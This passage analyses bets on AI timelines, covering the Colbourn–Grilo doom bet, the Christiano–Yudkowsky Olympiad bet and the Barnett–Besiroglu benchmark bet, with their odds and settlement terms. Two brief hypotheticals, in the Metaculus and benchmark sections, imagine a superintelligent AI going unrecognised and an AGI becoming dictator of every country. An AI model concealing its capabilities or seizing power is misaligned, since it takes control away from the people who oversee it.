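Caplan calls his second bet a much better deal for him because he will double his money in under four years. He adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### Why not take out a loan?

Kokotajlo's objection is that an ordinary loan would provide the same money at a lower cost. When he made it, he gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and money was useful to him only before that point. Whether he got the money from a bet or a bank loan, he would have to repay it only if the world survived. The borrower's credence in doom lowers the expected cost of both by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is better. The better choice is the one with the lower interest rate, so someone with good credit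 should turn down a bet at 21%, however likely they think doom is.

A commenter on the Grilo bet argued that Colbourn could instead have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. Even at a steady 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 by January 2028, well short of the bet's €20,000 plus inflation. His lack of bank credit therefore explains only part of his choice. Collateral matters too, since the final agreement with Grilo required none.

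Colbourn bet mainly to show how seriously he took the risk, and one commenter thought a loan would have done much less for his advocacy than a public bet. Colbourn also thought PauseAI could do more with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028, though that is an equally good reason to take out a loan. Another commenter complained that people who accept bad financial terms for the publicity make bets in general a worse guide to belief. The complaint is fair, because an onlooker who can't tell how much Colbourn valued the publicity can't put a lower bound on his credence.

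Caplan argues that pessimists would borrow massively to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This goes too far, because someone who gives doom a 50% chance also sees a 50% chance of living on with huge debts. Many pessimists also want to prevent the catastrophe, and may not know how to use borrowed money to do that. Kokotajlo said he already had enough money for his research and needed knowledge and help. He suggested a trade in which other people would act on his timelines for five years and he would act on theirs afterwards. Caplan's argument does have some force against a pessimist who has good credit and an urgent use for money but still borrows nothing.

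The same reasoning applies to financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI is further off or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

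### Shorter contracts, earlier milestones and charity

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to replace their long bet with a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu had outlined this approach in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022) for people who disagree about a long-term question but don't want to wait for the answer. The parties could settle each contract using, for example, the price on a prediction market. If someone betting on fast AI progress buys at 20% and the price is 35% two years later, they collect 15 cents for each dollar in the pot and can sign a new contract at 35%.

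A bet on what other people will think in two years can pay the fast side before the event, while money is still useful. But if the market stays sceptical until the month of the event, the fast side will lose every successive contract except the last, and by then its winnings may be worth little.

The parties could instead pick a milestone that comes before the world changes. Barnett pointed out that the achievements on his list fell well short of AGI, so the winner would probably still have a use for the money. Someone who discussed terms with Grilo proposed combining a milestone with payment up front. Grilo would hand over $50,000 and get $75,000 back if AI couldn't do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The extra $25,000 consisted of interest at 4.5% a year and a premium of one-fifth, which implied a 17% probability (1 − 1/1.2) that AI could do the job by then. Grilo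 declined because the sum was too large a part of his savings. He also expected AI to have largely automated software engineering by then, and doubted only that explosive growth would follow.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* ties all payments to US consumer prices from August 2026. Without indexing, 3% inflation would reduce the value of Moll's $40,000 to about $32,000 in today's money by early 2034. But indexing can't help someone who no longer has a use for money. If explosive growth made goods cheaper, the index would fall and Moll would owe MacAskill fewer dollars.

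Payments to charity help mainly when they come early. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. By then output per person will have jumped by 15%, and the charity may have missed its best chance to influence AI. Grilo's money, by contrast, reached PauseAI in 2024. Grilo was also more confident of being repaid because Colbourn had an altruistic motive, and found a donation easier to justify to his family.

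### Locked money and unsecured promises

A third party that holds both stakes removes the risk of default, but the bettors lose the use of their money. The Long Now Foundation runs such a service, called Long Bets. According to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, and the winner chooses a charity to receive both stakes and half the investment income. If two people stake $1,000 each for ten years and the fund earns 7% a year, the charity gets about $2,967. Either bettor could instead invest $1,000 at the same rate and give a charity about $1,967. Betting is better only for someone with at least a 66% chance of winning, so both sides must believe their chances are that high. If one person gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, both would do better to invest separately, even though they disagree by 20 percentage points.

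Locking up both stakes in an account that only kept pace with inflation would have made the growth bet a loss for Moll, on the slow side, even if he was certain to win. Over the seven and a half years, he could have turned his $40,000 into about $58,000 elsewhere at a real return of 5%, which is more than the whole $50,000 pot. Barnett and Besiroglu's 3:1 offer for 2030 drew a similar complaint, that the fast side would tie up its money for eight years for a return of 33%.

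The growth bettors chose not to use escrow. They call the bet an honour commitment backed by reputation, and each bets against a named opponent, so Cohen's claim on Andrew Ho doesn't depend on whether Moll pays. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), Jeff Kaufman describes doing the same on a smaller scale. When he trusts the other person enough for the sum involved, they agree to the bet and confirm it by email. A bettor who doubts that an opponent will pay can include that doubt in the break-even formula, because a chance of non-payment lowers the value of a win. If MacAskill thought Moll was 80% likely to pay, he would need a credence of 24% instead of 20% to break even.

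Trust matters more in an up-front bet because the sceptic pays first, in effect lending money to someone who doubts that anyone will be left to repay. One commenter on the Grilo bet was wary of the risk of not being repaid, since it would seem irrational for someone nearly sure of doom to set money aside for repayment. Grilo accepted the risk because he expected the world to look much the same in 2027, and thought that Colbourn would be no more alarmed by then and would pay.

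Collateral would protect the sceptic, but it defeats the purpose of paying first. If Colbourn must lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he could do more for PauseAI by giving it some of that €20,000 directly. He replied that he thought he had about an even chance of getting the collateral back. He was willing to bet up to $250,000 and considered putting up a house as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract would be unenforceable.

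bruce published a legal template to try to get round this. It turns the repayment into a conditional gift, which Colbourn owes if more than a billion biological humans are alive on each due date. bruce warns that the template may not be enforceable. The two instalments also offer some protection, since a sceptic who doesn't receive the first will know 18 months before the second is due.

### Grilo's Metaculus offer

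In January 2025 Grilo offered an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI. He would pay if the question resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and collect in January 2029 if it didn't. When someone asked who would take such a bet, he said the lack of takers more likely meant that people didn't really believe in short timelines.

Grilo's own arithmetic gives another explanation. He considered a bettor with a 60% chance of winning who expects to be paid in only 80% of the worlds where superintelligence arrives, but is certain to have to pay after losing. That bettor expects to gain 8% of the stake. With a 55% chance of winning, the same bettor would expect to lose money. Grilo suggested a later deadline for such people, but conceded that no deadline would be late enough for someone pessimistic enough about getting paid. One commenter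 wanted the money first and might have considered returning it in 2029 with an extra 50%. If Grilo could have earned a 5% return elsewhere, his break-even chance would then have been 19%, about half of what he had accepted with Colbourn.

Another critic described how the fast side could be right and still lose. Suppose a superintelligent system exists in 2027 and quietly takes on harder and harder tasks, but people don't recognize until 2030 that it was already superintelligent. Metaculus then resolves the question a year after the fast side has paid. The fast side would also lose if Metaculus closed before 2029 or removed the question. The slow side has no matching risk, because it collects whenever the question doesn't resolve in time.

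Grilo answered that changes to the question wouldn't obviously favour either side. He was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed the criteria, unless both parties wanted to continue. A similar clause could cover the closure of the site. He also suggested a later deadline, which would make late recognition less likely to matter but would change the bet by giving superintelligence more time to arrive. The parties could avoid this by setting two dates, one for the event and a later one for judging whether it had happened. The growth bet does this with a short gap between the dates. Output must jump by the last quarter of 2033, and the parties wait until early 2034 for the first official estimate.

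## One event by one date: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Christiano expected steady progress, with heavy investment and visibly faster economic growth before AI surpassed people. Yudkowsky thought AI could surpass people abruptly, with little of either happening first. They wanted to bet on it, but struggled to find an event in the next few years on which their probabilities clearly differed.

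Yudkowsky had suggested several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky lists ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the salaries either, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after the world had faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on rapid growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have collected his winnings until the world was clearly about to end.

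They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO, an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. An earlier proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, was to build an AI that could win a gold medal there. Forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance by 2025, and their median date was 2039. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

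Christiano first gave AI a 4% chance of winning gold, based on his memories of the contest in 2008. He then went through the problems from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive automated theorem prover would have done. He thought it could plausibly have won gold in two of those years, might just have managed it in four, and would probably have failed in the other four. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% as his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper.

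In February 2022 Christiano published both forecasts. He gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They staked "epistemic credit", meaning a reputation for good judgment, which Christiano counted in bits.

### What each result was worth

If an AI won gold, the result would favour Yudkowsky by 16% to 8%, or 2 to 1, which is one bit. If no AI won gold, it would favour Christiano by

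(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) = 1.095,

which is 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky stood to gain nearly eight times as much credit as he could lose.

The imbalance arises because both men thought gold unlikely, so their probabilities for no gold, 92% and 84%, were close in proportion. If they had said 67% and 33%, either result would have provided one bit of evidence.

Someone opened a market on the bet at Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, and converted these ratios into stakes. If each man started with 1,000 units and they bet at 9:1, Christiano might stake 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Yudkowsky would then have twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, while Christiano would be only 8% ahead after four years without one.

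An onlooker who trusted both forecasts equally would have given an AI a 12% chance of winning gold. If an AI won gold, her confidence that Yudkowsky's probability was the better one would rise from 50% to 67%. If none did, her confidence in Christiano's would rise from 50% to 52%. On average, the result would remove about 1% of her uncertainty about whose probability was better, compared with 32% for the invented four-year bet between forecasters with medians of 3 and 15 years.

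Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance, so a gold would show that he had been less wrong than Christiano, but not that he had predicted it. During the 2021 exchange, someone suggested betting on an easier milestone, one that Yudkowsky would put well above 50% and Christiano would still put below it. Yudkowsky replied that he expected it to be very hard to find anything he would put at 75% and Christiano at 25%, because the future isn't that easy to predict.

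Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if an AI won gold, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if so. At 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold medal, but he would have lost 0.39 bits without one, instead of 0.13 at 16%. After emailing him, Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

Christiano was also uneasy that one commenter took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance of gold even higher than 16%. He replied that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion and his own probability to be closer to 50%. If many people who expect gradual progress also give gold more than a 16% chance, a gold medal is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory of sudden progress.

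### The planned update and the objection to it

Christiano wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise to AI far beyond human ability) from 30% to 50%. He would also suspect that he was generally too sure of his forecasts.

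These figures imply how much his estimates should have fallen if there was no gold. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the answer. If Christiano gave an 8% chance to news that would raise his estimate from 25% to 40%, the other 92% of cases should have lowered it to 23.7%. His hard takeoff estimate should also have fallen, from 30% to 28.3%. Four years without a gold would have changed his estimates only slightly, which is reasonable given how strongly he expected failure.

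He also listed reasons not to read too much into the result. He had never worked on theorem proving, and the forecast mostly tested his intuition about it. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his belief that progress is smooth in areas where many people compete.

Christiano originally added that if there was a gold medal, people should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would give Yudkowsky only 1.05 times the weight after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.005 times the weight if there was none. Christiano replied that the factor of two followed from treating the two men as rival experts in a mixture, with each gaining or losing weight according to their forecasts. But he conceded that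 the bet was between two people who had each thought for a few hours, so its result was imperfect evidence about their models of AI, and he moved the claim to a footnote.

One can put a number on this concession. Suppose there is a probability *w* that the gap between 8% and 16% reflects a real difference between the two models of AI, and that otherwise both models imply 12%. A gold medal then favours Yudkowsky's model by

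(12 + 4*w*) / (12 − 4*w*).

This is 2 when *w* is 100% and 1.4 when *w* is 50%. The objector's 1.05 corresponds to a *w* of 7%, which seems too low, since Yudkowsky's openness to sudden jumps seems to be part of why he went higher. But a *w* of 100% is hard to defend, because Christiano's number had doubled within a week without any news about AI. If he had stayed at 4%, a gold medal would have been worth two bits, so a few hours with old exam papers changed the score by as much as the medal itself.

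The choice of question weakens the evidence further. Christiano later described his first, very low estimates as a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's forecasts that Yudkowsky disagreed with most. Someone who can pick the weakest of an opponent's opinions will often find a mistake, even if the opponent's general outlook is better.

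### What would count as a gold medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano had never quite agreed on which event they were betting on. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle and forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but his 8% was the probability that an AI built before an Olympiad would solve that Olympiad's problems.

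Shortly before the 2025 contest, he explained his terms in a comment on the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would have put the chance of gold at 10% if developers could keep attempting the 2025 paper until December, which would have reduced the evidence from a gold medal to about two-thirds of a bit. His probability would have been much higher if they could attempt any past paper with no deadline.

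"Built before the IMO" meant that before the exam, the software was written, the computers existed and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever one won gold. Christiano would give the company the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came within a week of the Olympiad, but would grow more suspicious after that.

Traders had already argued about this clause. Early in 2025, one of them wanted a new OpenAI model to count if it could win gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Another pointed out that the model hadn't existed before that Olympiad. Christiano settled it by replying in the market's comments that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

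The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, as the students did. If a company reported only the time its AI spent on the problems it solved, Christiano would assume that the AI had split its time evenly between all the problems it hadn't yet solved. If the company wouldn't disclose the time at all and the AI seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume it had exceeded the limit.

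He accepted proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. People could translate the problems into the formal language, as long as the translation wouldn't really help a human contestant. He followed the Grand Challenge in allowing no partial credit, though he didn't intend to quibble over whether a solution deserved six points or seven.

For the separate 4% forecast, Christiano needed a way to pick the hardest problem before anyone had seen the exam. He chose problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). The exceptions reflect his belief that combinatorics is hardest for machines.

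Commenters criticized this rule for opposite reasons. One thought that solving the "hardest" problem was more likely than winning gold, because the Olympiad's organizers choose problems that are hard for people. A machine could have solved problem 3 from the 2005 Olympiad, an inequality, with a one-line proof. A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued that winning gold was much easier. This commenter noted that a program built for the standard problem types might have scored 35 points on the 2015 Olympiad without coming close to solving problem 6.

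A silver medal would not have changed the bet's outcome. Christiano gave bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than gold, and gave Yudkowsky no credit for either unless Yudkowsky made a forecast about them. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reported that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four problems and scored 28 points. They would also have failed the time limit, since they ran for two to three days. They solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

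### The results in July 2025

The students sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July in Queensland, Australia. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), a gold medal required 35 points out of 42, the score for five complete solutions. Three of the six British contestants scored full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth.

On 19 July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced in a thread, reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a specially trained version of Google's Gemini had solved the same five. Neither system matched the five contestants who had perfect scores, as Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score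 at top maths contest* (2025) reported.

The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. OpenAI hadn't officially entered, according to GDN Online, and hired its own graders. Some commenters on the forum post were annoyed that OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony, and doubted its medal because the Olympiad hadn't tested the model.

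The table compares Christiano's conditions with what the companies reported.

| Condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five, for 35 points | Five, for 35 points |
| Defensible grading | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists, unanimous |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Formal or ordinary language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
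| Built before the Olympiad | Result announced 5 days after the exam | Result announced 3 days after the exam |
| Hardest problem solved | No | No |

The weakest evidence concerns how the companies obtained the solutions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the Olympiad "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and any human involvement. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on Olympiad mathematics. Christiano's terms allowed such preparation if it was finished before the exam, and only Google could vouch for that. But he had asked for a credible public announcement, not an audit, and both companies made theirs within his one-week grace period.

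The rule for picking the hardest problem worked smoothly. Problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied. No AI solved it, so Christiano's 4% forecast did well, but he scored nothing because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the same event. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits.

The disagreement over the date didn't matter in the end, because an AI that existed in July and could win gold on a new exam paper met both Christiano's terms and Yudkowsky's looser ones. That spring, Yudkowsky had told traders on the Manifold page that he expected to work out with Christiano how their debate had been settled. The market's terms required only one of them to acknowledge success, and it resolved to yes after Christiano did.

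Other traders who bet on success did badly, in a market that seemed to cover the same event. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money market, would pay them only if the IMO Grand Challenge or the organizers of a separate prize for open-source models showed that an AI had won. Shares in "no" traded at 99.9 cents on the dollar despite the gold medals. The condition that Yudkowsky had dismissed as foolish in 2021 could still reverse a result.

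A $500 bet on the Olympiad is better evidence of foresight. Early in 2023 a forum user bet Michael Vassar, who once ran the institute where Yudkowsky works, at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. The terms resembled those of a Metaculus question but dropped the open-source condition, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. The user thought an AI gold was more than 50% likely, and the 2025 results met the condition as the user described it. Anyone who still put the chance at 16%, as Yudkowsky had, should have taken Vassar's side of the bet and would have lost $500.

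The user was less accurate about the method. They expected a system that improves by practising on proofs a computer can check, which is roughly how AlphaProof won silver, but the systems from Google and OpenAI wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

### Was the progress gradual or sudden?

When the bet ended, one commenter admitted losing track of the original disagreement. The commenter recalled that people had conflated two of Christiano's beliefs, that powerful AI was a long way off and that progress towards it would be smooth. The gold medal is evidence mainly about the first, because either steep but smooth progress or a sudden leap could have led to gold by 2025.

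The details of the contest fit gradual progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale for Olympiad problems runs up to about 50. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 5 to 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had one very hard problem and five that existing systems could nearly manage.

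Epoch AI concludes that the medal was an incremental step, mostly in reliability, because each system had to submit one proof per problem and made no logical errors on five of them. The failure on problem 6 rules out only extremely rapid progress. If the year's second-hardest problem had been rated 40 for difficulty, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won the bet even though AI was just as capable. He had worried about this in 2022, when he noted that the AI would have four chances to get an easy exam.

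His detailed expectations were partly right. He had thought gold would most likely go to a traditional theorem prover, in a year when four solutions were enough. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea. Language models won gold instead, in a year that required five solutions, but they still couldn't solve the hard combinatorics problem.

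The result still surprised people close to the work. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that a colleague asked him about a gold medal in 2025 during his first week at OpenAI, and he thought it "really unlikely". One of his colleagues wrote that the result surprised even many researchers inside the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). Manifold traders had put the chance at 82% in the spring and only 45% shortly before the exam.

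But a result can be surprising without being a jump in progress. Wei placed the Olympiad at the end of a series of mathematics tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Each step is about ten times the last, and AI systems climbed them quickly. Christiano said just before the Olympiad that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is a large error about speed and should count against his timeline, but it is much weaker evidence that progress comes in jumps.

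He had planned how he would update on something close to this. If an AI won gold in some years but not all, without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less. He didn't say how much less, so nobody can check whether he updated enough.

In 2021 Christiano proposed a side bet that would have better tested the question behind their debate. It was on how many problems an AI would solve if it won gold. He put the chance of a perfect score at about 20%, and guessed that Yudkowsky, who thought AI might leap past human level, would say at least 50%. They never agreed on this bet, and Yudkowsky never confirmed the figure. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, the actual result of five solved problems, short of a perfect score, would have favoured Christiano by 80% to 50%, or 0.68 bits. He would have recovered about two-thirds of the credit he lost on the medal.

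## A count of benchmarks: the Barnett and Besiroglu bet

The Olympiad bet depended on a single exam, and one harder problem could have reversed the result. A basket bet reduces that kind of luck by having the parties list several events and bet on whether at least a set number of them will happen by a given date. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both later worked at Epoch AI, listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen.

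They were answering a forum post, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" is effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. After a week of striking research papers, the post's author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. The author soon withdrew the call to sound an alarm but stood by the estimate of how soon human-level AI might arrive.

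Barnett and Besiroglu thought the 30% claim was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000, either at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026 or at 3:1 odds in their own favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

| Event | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | An AI scores above 80% in every subject |
| A huge training run | One run uses more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices |
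| MATH, competition problems for school students | An AI scores above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, programming problems | An AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt, passing every test |
| Mathematical Olympiad | An AI wins gold on Christiano's terms |
| Dish-washing robot | A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher in under 120% of the average human time, with an error rate below 1% |
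| Tesla's self-driving software | It makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The forum user Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to put the chance of at least two events by 2026 above 50%, and Helm-Burger had to put the chance by 2030 above 75%. These thresholds are nearly consistent, because if two events have an even chance of happening within 3.7 years, and that rate holds, they have a 76% chance within 7.7 years.

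Readers disagreed widely about the list. One who worked with robots predicted that only the huge training run would happen by 2030. Another expected all seven events by 2024. Barnett thought he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

### How a count changes the odds

Suppose someone gives each of the seven events a 30% chance and believes they are independent. The chance that none happens is 0.7^7, or 8%, and the chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7^6, or 25%. That leaves a 67% chance that at least two happen and the fast side wins. This person should therefore take the fast side at even odds, despite thinking each event unlikely.

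If each event has probability *p*, the chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)^6 × (1 + 6*p*).

But the events may depend on a common cause, such as the general rate of AI progress. In the extreme case, they all happen or none does, and the chance of at least two is *p*.

| Chance of each event | At least two, if independent | At least two, if all seven happen or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10% |
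| 15% | 28% | 15% |
| 23% | 50% | 23% |
| 30% | 67% | 30% |
| 34% | 75% | 34% |

If the events are independent, the fast side breaks even when each event has a 23% chance for the 2026 bet and a 34% chance for the 2030 bet. If the events are perfectly correlated, the break-even chances are 50% and 75%. The true break-even chances lie somewhere between. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, which gives each event a 50% chance, or slow, which gives each a 10% chance. Each event then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance of at least two is 54%.

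The events on real lists also vary in difficulty, so the easiest ones matter most. Two independent events at 70% each have a 49% chance of both happening. Adding five more at 5% each raises the chance of at least two happening to only 59%. A bettor on the slow side therefore gets little protection from including a very hard task, such as one that requires a robot nobody can build, if the same list contains two tests that AI is about to pass.

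The slow side can lose its whole advantage by misjudging one event. If each of the seven events has a 15% chance of happening, the slow side has a 72% chance of winning. If one of them is instead nearly certain, the slow side wins only if none of the other six happens, and its chance falls to 38%.

### Whether the offer contradicted the claim

Several readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the claim it was meant to answer. The fire-alarm post put the chance of dangerous AI at a little over 30%, while Barnett and Besiroglu were asking for a probability above 50% or 75% on a different outcome. One critic said he roughly agreed with the post but still wouldn't take the bet.

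The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose someone gives dangerous AI exactly a 30% chance of arriving by April 2029 and is certain that at least two of the seven events would come with it. That contributes 30 percentage points towards the 75% needed for the 2030 bet. The other 45 must come from cases without dangerous AI, where two events would need a 64% chance. The 2026 bet is hardly easier to accept. If the 30% is spread evenly over the post's window, which opens in April 2025, only about 5 points fall before the deadline, and two events would need a 47% chance in the remaining cases. Someone could agree with the post and still reject both the 64% and the 47%.

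Barnett replied that anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give these lesser achievements a much higher one. He said he would be "genuinely baffled" by someone who thought AGI could be imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve math word problems. But this argument only supports a probability above 30%, not necessarily one as high as 50%.

The post's author didn't accept even the general point. In the scenario behind the post, AI becomes extremely good at software engineering while its understanding of the physical world barely improves. The author thought only the MMLU and APPS conditions were likely to be met in that scenario, though it was plausible that the two mathematics conditions would be too. Another reader said an AGI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes.

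To contradict a 30% claim, the slow side has to offer odds that imply a probability below 30% for the same event. At 3:1 against dangerous AI, which implies a 25% probability, the post's author would expect to gain 5 cents on each dollar in the pot, and a sceptic who put the probability at 10% would expect to gain 15 cents. The author's winnings might arrive too late to be useful, so it would be more practical to bet on an earlier milestone towards the feared event. One commenter suggested an AI company with "an AI writing essential algorithms", because none of the seven events would be strong evidence about runaway self-improvement.

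Other readers made the opposite complaint, that anyone who gave two such events even odds by 2026 must also believe in short timelines. Barnett disagreed. He argued that AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and that each time it mastered one, researchers invented a harder one. He saw a huge gap between high scores and a large effect on the economy.

Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks as "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views", meaning views of how abruptly AI will go from useful to world-changing. People who expect a sudden change may foresee almost no economic effect beforehand, so they can't bet on growth, but they do expect benchmark scores to rise first. Both camps could therefore bet on benchmarks, but a result that both expect can't show which of them is right.

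The benchmarks weren't perfectly neutral either. A reader who expected uneven progress imagined an AI on the verge of AGI that scored 99%, 40%, 98% and 80% on four tasks. That AI would fail the MMLU condition, which required more than 80% in every subject.

### Two early concessions

In mid-2022, Google's Minerva model solved more than half of the MATH problems. Until then, Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset, including its creators' view that it was hard. He then downloaded it and found that many problems needed only routine substitution, and that software such as Wolfram Alpha could already solve some of them. The earlier record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which are the bets' break-even points.

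Barnett mainly concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A critic replied that if existing models had this ability without anyone noticing, that was also a reason to expect faster progress. The critic proposed a second bet with a better test in place of MATH, but Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset and didn't want to be careless again. Passing an easy test is weaker evidence of mathematical talent, but the critic's point stands because Barnett had put MATH on the list doubting that AI could pass it.

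Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline. Nobody had yet shown that two of the events had happened. OpenAI's new GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that average didn't show how it scored on the weakest of the 57 subjects. One reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, and Barnett replied that the terms counted the cost of a single training run, not of a machine. He didn't want to face years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

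In a retrospective comment that March, Barnett found poor reasoning behind nearly every item on the list. On MMLU, guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. A reader thought his criticism too harsh, because ordinary people score only about 35%. The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would rise 128-fold in another three and a half years, easily meeting the computing condition.

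APPS had a more serious flaw than being too easy. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, had shown that incorrect programs could pass all of the APPS tests. Barnett had missed this, so he had bet on a score that partly measured how lax the tests were. He also suspected that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty of the Olympiad. He had meant the Tesla condition to represent human-level driving, then realised that most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The robot condition was the only one that still seemed to him a sound prediction.

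Listing seven benchmarks offered little protection because most of the errors came from the same habit. Barnett had based the thresholds on reputations and round numbers without examining the tests or extrapolating the trends. He was surprised that so few people had taken the other side of the bet. Someone suggested that people who professed short timelines might not believe in them, but Barnett thought few of them had noticed how weak the benchmarks were either.

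### Where the seven events stand

Because both men conceded, nobody had to count the events on 1 January 2026. The table gives the position on the terms as written.

| Event | Position at the 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| MATH | Scores had passed 90%, with some doubt about leaked test problems |
| MMLU | Average scores were well above 80%, but the terms required every subject |
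| APPS | Usually counted as met, on tests that accept some wrong programs |
| Training run | Depends on a credible cost estimate for one run |
| Dish-washing robot | Not met |
| Tesla | Not met |

Once the Olympiad condition was met, the fast side needed only one more, and MATH was the best candidate. The terms excluded any result from a model that had trained on the test problems. One commenter cited a 2024 study as significant evidence that this had happened. Another replied that the study changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for people too, and did not test people on the new versions.

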